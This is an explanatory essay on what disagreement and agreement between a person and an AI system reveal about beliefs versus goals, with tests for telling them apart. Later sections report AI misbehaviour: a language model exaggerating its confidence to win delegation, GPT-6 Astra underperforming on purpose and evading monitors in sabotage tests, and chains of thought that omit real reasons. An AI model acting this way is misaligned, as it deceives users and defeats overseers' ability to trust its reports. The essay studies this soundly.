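When agents share even some of their errors, their consensus can be little more reliable than one agent's answer. Suppose the five agents are copies that all give the same wrong answer to 15 per cent of questions. On the rest, each copy makes its own random mistakes about 6 per cent of the time, so each is still right on about 80 per cent of all questions. If all five agree, the probability that they are right is only about 81 per cent. Voting can correct the random mistakes but not the shared ones, so accuracy cannot rise above 85 per cent however many copies vote.

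The results of Choi and colleagues suggest that copies of the same model share errors. On medical questions, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent was right 78.7 per cent of the time, and a vote of five copies was right 79.4 per cent. If each copy had erred independently, with the same chance of error on every question, the vote would have been right at least 93 per cent of the time. On arithmetic, voting raised accuracy from 81 to 99 per cent, so most mistakes must have been random slips that differed between copies. The gain from voting will change with newer models, but better reasoning alone does not make copies err independently.

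Disagreement between copies of a model can be more useful than agreement. Konigsberg accepts that widely varying answers may indicate a difficult or ambiguous question, which someone could check another way. When the copies agree, running more of them mainly shows how consistently the model gives that answer. Giving the copies different documents, or comparing their past answers with known outcomes, can provide evidence about whether the answer is true.

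## What persistent divergence between a human and an AI would reveal

Suppose a person and an AI system face the project decision together, where proceeding pays 3 if E is true and −2 if it is false, and stopping pays 0. The AI system recommends proceeding, and the person wants to stop. Each has read the other's recommendation and had time to respond, but neither has changed sides. Unless one of them is indifferent, this cannot happen when all the premises of Cave and Bacharach's theorem hold, so at least one premise is false. The divergence alone does not show which, because any of six failures could produce it:

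- They are answering different questions. The AI system might take "proceed" to mean a small trial, while the person takes it to mean a full launch.
- They have different goals. The AI system might care less about the cost of failure.
- They have different priors, like the two agents who read the same report and ended at 3/4 and 1/4.
- One of them has updated incorrectly, perhaps by counting the same evidence twice.
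- One of them is not reporting honestly.
- Their choices are not common knowledge. The AI system might not know whether the person took in its recommendation or only skimmed the log.

The divergence also doesn't show that the AI system is at fault. The person may have made a mistake, and if the two differ only in their priors, perhaps neither made one.

If the human and the AI report different probabilities and also make different choices, a difference in goals cannot fully explain the divergence, because Aumann's theorem does not involve payoffs. Goals would matter only by giving one side a reason to misreport. If both sides have read the same log, a lack of common knowledge cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 3/4 and 1/4, because common 0.95-belief is enough to keep their probabilities close when the other premises hold.

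### Inferring a belief from a choice

With these payoffs, the threshold for proceeding is a probability of 0.4. An observer who knows the payoffs can infer only that an agent that proceeds has a probability of at least 0.4, and that one that stops has a probability of at most 0.4. The observer can narrow the range by changing the payoffs. If success brings a gain of g and failure a loss of l, proceeding is worthwhile when the probability of success, q, is above l/(g + l). An agent that proceeds when this threshold is 0.7 and stops when it is 0.8 has a probability between 0.7 and 0.8.

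*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses an agent choosing between two treatments to show how choices can reveal an agent's model of the world if its utility is known. It also states a general theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Suppose an experimenter can intervene on each part of an agent's environment, and the agent always responds with a nearly optimal policy. Under certain regularity conditions, the agent's responses determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff, with an error that shrinks to zero as the responses become optimal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that recovers an agent's own model with limited error if the agent's behaviour is consistent enough with that model.

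These methods work only if the agent's behaviour varies with the payoffs. A system that recommended proceeding whatever the payoffs would reveal very little about its probability for E. The observer must also know what the agent values, which is often what is in doubt.

### When a different goal looks like a different belief

Now suppose the person and the AI system both assign E a probability of 1/4. The person expects to lose 0.75 by proceeding, so she stops. The AI system counts the loss from failure as 0.5 instead of 2, which lowers its threshold to 0.5/3.5, or 1/7. It expects to gain

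(1/4 × 3) − (3/4 × 0.5) = 0.375,

so it proceeds. An observer who assumed that it shared the person's payoffs would conclude that it gave E a probability of at least 0.4. The person might then try to persuade it that E is unlikely, although they already agree about that.

Whether further choices would expose the mistake depends on why the AI system counts the loss as 0.5. If it counts every loss at a quarter of its real size, the observer can offer it a bet that wins 1 if E is true and loses 1 if E is false, and then the opposite bet. The system expects to gain about 0.06 from the first and 0.69 from the second, so it accepts both. An agent that counted losses in full could not expect to gain from both, whatever its probability for E.

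The AI system might instead count both gains and losses at a quarter of their real size when E is false. Its utility is then state-dependent, meaning that the value of a reward depends on which state is true. A reward if E is true has a weight of 1/4 in its decisions, and the same reward if E is false has a weight of 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. Because these weights are in the ratio 4:3, the system makes the same choice in any bet on E as it would if it shared the person's payoffs and gave E a probability of 4/7. New evidence does not help the observer tell the two cases apart, because a report that triples the odds on E has the same effect on the choices in both.

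Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general argument. Let μ(s) be an agent's probability for state s, and let u(s, x) be the value it places on outcome x in that state. Now replace μ with any other set of positive probabilities, ν, and multiply the values in each state by μ(s)/ν(s). In the expected value of an act, each new probability is multiplied by its new value:

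ν(s) × [μ(s)/ν(s)] × u(s, x) = μ(s) × u(s, x).

Every act keeps the same expected value, so the agent's choices stay the same. Even someone who knew how the agent would choose between any two acts could not work out its probabilities without assuming something about its utility.

Aumann and Savage discussed this problem in letters, and Savage admitted that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". In Tsakas's adaptation of their example, a woman thinks that her paralysed husband has only a 10 per cent chance of recovering. She values money 81 times as much if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. When an insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed, she will therefore pay at most $10,000 for it. Someone who assumed that a dollar was worth the same to her in either case would infer that she gave him a 90 per cent chance of recovering.

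Some theorists see no problem, since every pair of probabilities and utilities that fits the choices predicts the same choices. That is enough to predict how the woman will bet, but her husband's employer might want to know his real chance of recovery before extending his contract. A person who disagrees with an AI system also needs to know whether they differ in beliefs or in goals, because more evidence might correct a mistaken belief but would not change a goal.

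Tsakas assumes that the agent chooses rationally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is much worse without that assumption. The paper describes an agent by a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it. The AI system that recommends proceeding might want the project to succeed and choose well, or it might want the project to fail and consistently choose the action that is worst by its own standards. Observing it in more situations would not show which is true.

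Preferring the simpler explanation of an agent's behaviour would not reveal its goal either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the original. This part of their argument assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rewards or planners that behaviour cannot supply. They wrote about AI systems that learn what people want, but a person trying to work out what an AI system wants has the same difficulty. The tests below therefore assume that both sides usually choose what they expect to be best by their own standards.

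### Tests that separate the explanations

The person and the AI system should first check that they mean the same thing by E and by "proceed". The following tests can then help identify the cause.

| Test | One possible result | The other possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose all the evidence to both sides | They converge, so they had different information | They still differ, so look at priors, updating and goals |
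| Allow more computation | They converge, so one side had not worked out what the evidence implied | They still differ, so the cause is probably not a lack of reasoning |
| Repeat the query | The answer varies, which suggests chance or indecision | The answer is stable, so the cause is systematic |
| Vary the stakes | The AI system switches where its stated probability predicts | It switches elsewhere, so its payoffs differ or its report is false |
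| Elicit probabilities under a proper scoring rule | The probabilities differ, which suggests different beliefs | The probabilities match, which suggests different goals |
| Offer bets on both sides of E | The AI system takes at most one side, as a single probability would predict | It takes both sides, so it discounts losses |

Disclosure is more informative if both sides record their probabilities before and after it. The two agents who read the same report both tripled their odds, so they interpreted it the same way and must have disagreed before reading it. If both had started at 1/2 and one had moved to 3/4 and the other to 1/4, they would have disagreed about what the report meant. Either way their priors differ, because a full prior includes how likely each report is in each state. If an agent updates incorrectly, its final probability does not follow from its own stated prior and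 view of how strong the evidence is.

More computation can help either side, as it helped Chu and Shen's larger model. If extra reasoning leaves the disagreement unchanged, different priors or goals become more likely explanations, though both sides may still be missing the same argument.

An AI system that recommends proceeding in 55 out of 100 runs of the same query has no settled disagreement with the person. People can also waver. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who must choose between options she cannot compare may reverse her choice the next time, and so appear irrational to a system that learns from her choices. Letting both sides answer "undecided" would avoid this confusion. A stable answer rules out only random variation, since a systematic error or a lie can also be repeated.

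Varying the stakes tests whether the AI system's choices match its stated probability. Suppose the system reports a probability of 1/4 for E, and success still pays 3. If it shares the person's payoffs, it should proceed when failure costs less than 1 and stop when failure costs more. A system that counted losses at a quarter of their size would keep proceeding until failure cost 4.

A proper scoring rule rewards a stated probability so that an agent with no other stake in the event does best by reporting what it believes. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that reports r earns 1 − (1 − r)² if E is true and 1 − r² if E is false. These rewards are never negative, so an AI system that discounted only losses would honestly report 1/4. A system that discounted everything that happened when E was false would report 4/7, the same misleading number you would infer from its bets. The woman with the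 paralysed husband would likewise report a 90 per cent chance of recovery.

Tsakas proposes avoiding this by asking about something in which the agent has no stake. Suppose the observer tells the AI system that a reviewer has predicted E, but that there is a 50 per cent chance the reviewer was only guessing. The observer then asks how likely it is that the reviewer was guessing if E is true, and how likely if E is false. Each answer earns a reward only in the case it concerns, so it does not matter how much the system values rewards in one case compared with the other.

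Suppose it answers 1/4 if E is true and 3/4 if E is false. Let x be its probability for E after hearing the prediction. The two answers must average out to the stated 50 per cent chance of guessing:

x/4 + 3(1 − x)/4 = 1/2, so x = 1/2.

By Bayes' rule, the system's probability for E, given that the reviewer was guessing, is (1/4 × 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/4. Because a guess carries no information, this was also its probability before it received the prediction. A system that had really started at 4/7, and gave the same weight to an expert's prediction, would have answered about 0.38 and 0.85. The method works only if the system accepts the 50 per cent figure and if, once the truth of E is fixed, its utility doesn't depend on whether the reviewer was guessing.

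### When the AI system has a reason to mislead

An AI system that wants to influence the decision can defeat many of these tests. Suppose the person will proceed if the system reports a probability of at least 0.4. The system assigns E a probability of 1/4 and expects a payoff of 0.375 from the project, as in the example where it counts a failure as a loss of only 0.5. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.4 lowers its expected score by (0.40 − 0.25)² = 0.0225, so it gains by exaggerating unless a point of score is worth more than about 17 times a point of project payoff. If the person would learn whether E was true only by proceeding, the rule could not score a report that led her to stop.

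*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a system with this kind of motive. In the model, an AI agent knows its chance of completing each task and tells a user whether its confidence is high or low. It earns a fee whenever she delegates the task, even if it fails. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-period game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

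Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 per cent of those it would probably complete. A claim of high confidence therefore less than doubled the odds that a task was one it would probably complete. They estimate that 71 per cent of the resulting loss to a trusting user came from information missing from the model's reports, so a more sceptical user could not have recovered that part of the loss.

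The experiment gave the model a reason to exaggerate, so it does not show how often models mislead people in ordinary use. But it suggests another test, comparing reports with and without the incentive. On real mathematics questions, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when the researchers simply asked for its confidence, so it was already overconfident without the incentive. The gap rose to 0.192 when the model was playing the game, which shows the effect of the incentive.

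A strategic system can also give the same false answer every time, accept a losing bet to support a false report, or disclose only the evidence that helps its case. The person can check the documents it produces but may not know what it has left out. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal as an open problem. It also includes the question of how to reward reports that change the probability of the event they describe.

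### Evidence from reasoning and internal activity

An observer may be able to examine the process behind an AI system's reports and choices. Many language models generate text while working towards an answer, called a chain of thought. If a system estimated the chance of E at 1/4 in its chain of thought and then dismissed the consequences of failure as unimportant, that would point to a difference in goals. But the system also writes its chain of thought, and may leave out the real reason for a choice.

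OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes this evidence as less reliable than it was for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

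These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Its chain of thought may therefore still be useful for finding an honest mistake, such as a misread document, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the system is being honest. OpenAI says the results underline the need for methods that do not depend on the chain of thought. The evidence could become weaker still. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts fear Astra's "looped" design will lead other companies to build models whose reasoning people cannot read at all.

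Internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside a model as it processes text, offer another kind of evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce it now or later. Researchers can then list the words a model is ready to use at a given moment, even if it never writes them. In tests of several models, the lens picked up signs that a model had noticed a bug in code or recognised that it was being evaluated.

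Some of these patterns also affect what a model does. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked, then tested it without asking it to reflect. On a test of whether it would admit it had invented a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the internal patterns for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. On a second test of honesty, removing such patterns reversed only part of the improvement.

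The lens still cannot settle the project dispute. It lists separate words without showing how the model connects them. If "unlikely", "success" and "cost" appeared together, an observer would not know whether the model considered success unlikely or a high cost unlikely. The list also gives no probability for E to compare with the 0.4 threshold. The researchers cannot interpret some lists, and well-practised behaviour may not involve these patterns at all. Gurnee and colleagues consider the method useful for monitoring but do not claim it is sufficient.

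### What agreement fails to reveal

The same difficulties arise when the person and the AI system agree. Suppose both give E a probability of 1/2. The person proceeds when the probability is above 0.4 and the AI system when it is above 1/7, so both proceed, and their choices don't show that their goals differ. If new evidence lowers both probabilities to 0.3, the person stops and the AI system continues. The difference in goals affects their choices only when the probability is between 1/7 and 0.4.

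Agreement can also hide different beliefs about how the world works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes two causal models that a medical AI system might have learned. The models make identical predictions for ordinary patients, including a good outcome for 60 per cent on treatment 1 and 40 per cent on treatment 0. Their predictions differ for patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure.

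| Patients | Causal model | Good outcomes on treatment 1 | Good outcomes on treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Either | 60% | 40% |
| Taking the second drug | First | 80% | 20% |
| Taking the second drug | Second | 40% | 80% |

If a doctor's beliefs fit the first model and the AI system's fit the second, they can agree on every ordinary patient. They will disagree about the first patient who takes the second drug, even though neither was wrong about any earlier case. The observer cannot predict this disagreement from past choices, even with full knowledge of the payoffs and of how each treatment works in ordinary patients.

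Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour sometimes rules out particular choices in a new situation, especially when the condition the change imposes was already common. In this example it rules out neither treatment. They also prove that no one can tell from behaviour alone whether an AI system believes its decisions are fair or harmful. A person who agrees with all of its decisions might still reject its reasons for them. Testing the person and the AI system on unusual cases, such as patients taking the second drug, would reveal more than further agreement on ordinary ones.

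An AI system may argue for a shared choice that it does not prefer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had previously rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. But just after the forced choice, the lens showed a strong signal for the word "BUT", which was much weaker when the forced choice matched the model's preference. When the researchers instead began the reply with a factual error or an obviously wrong account of someone else's preference, the model argued for the error in only 3 per cent of cases.
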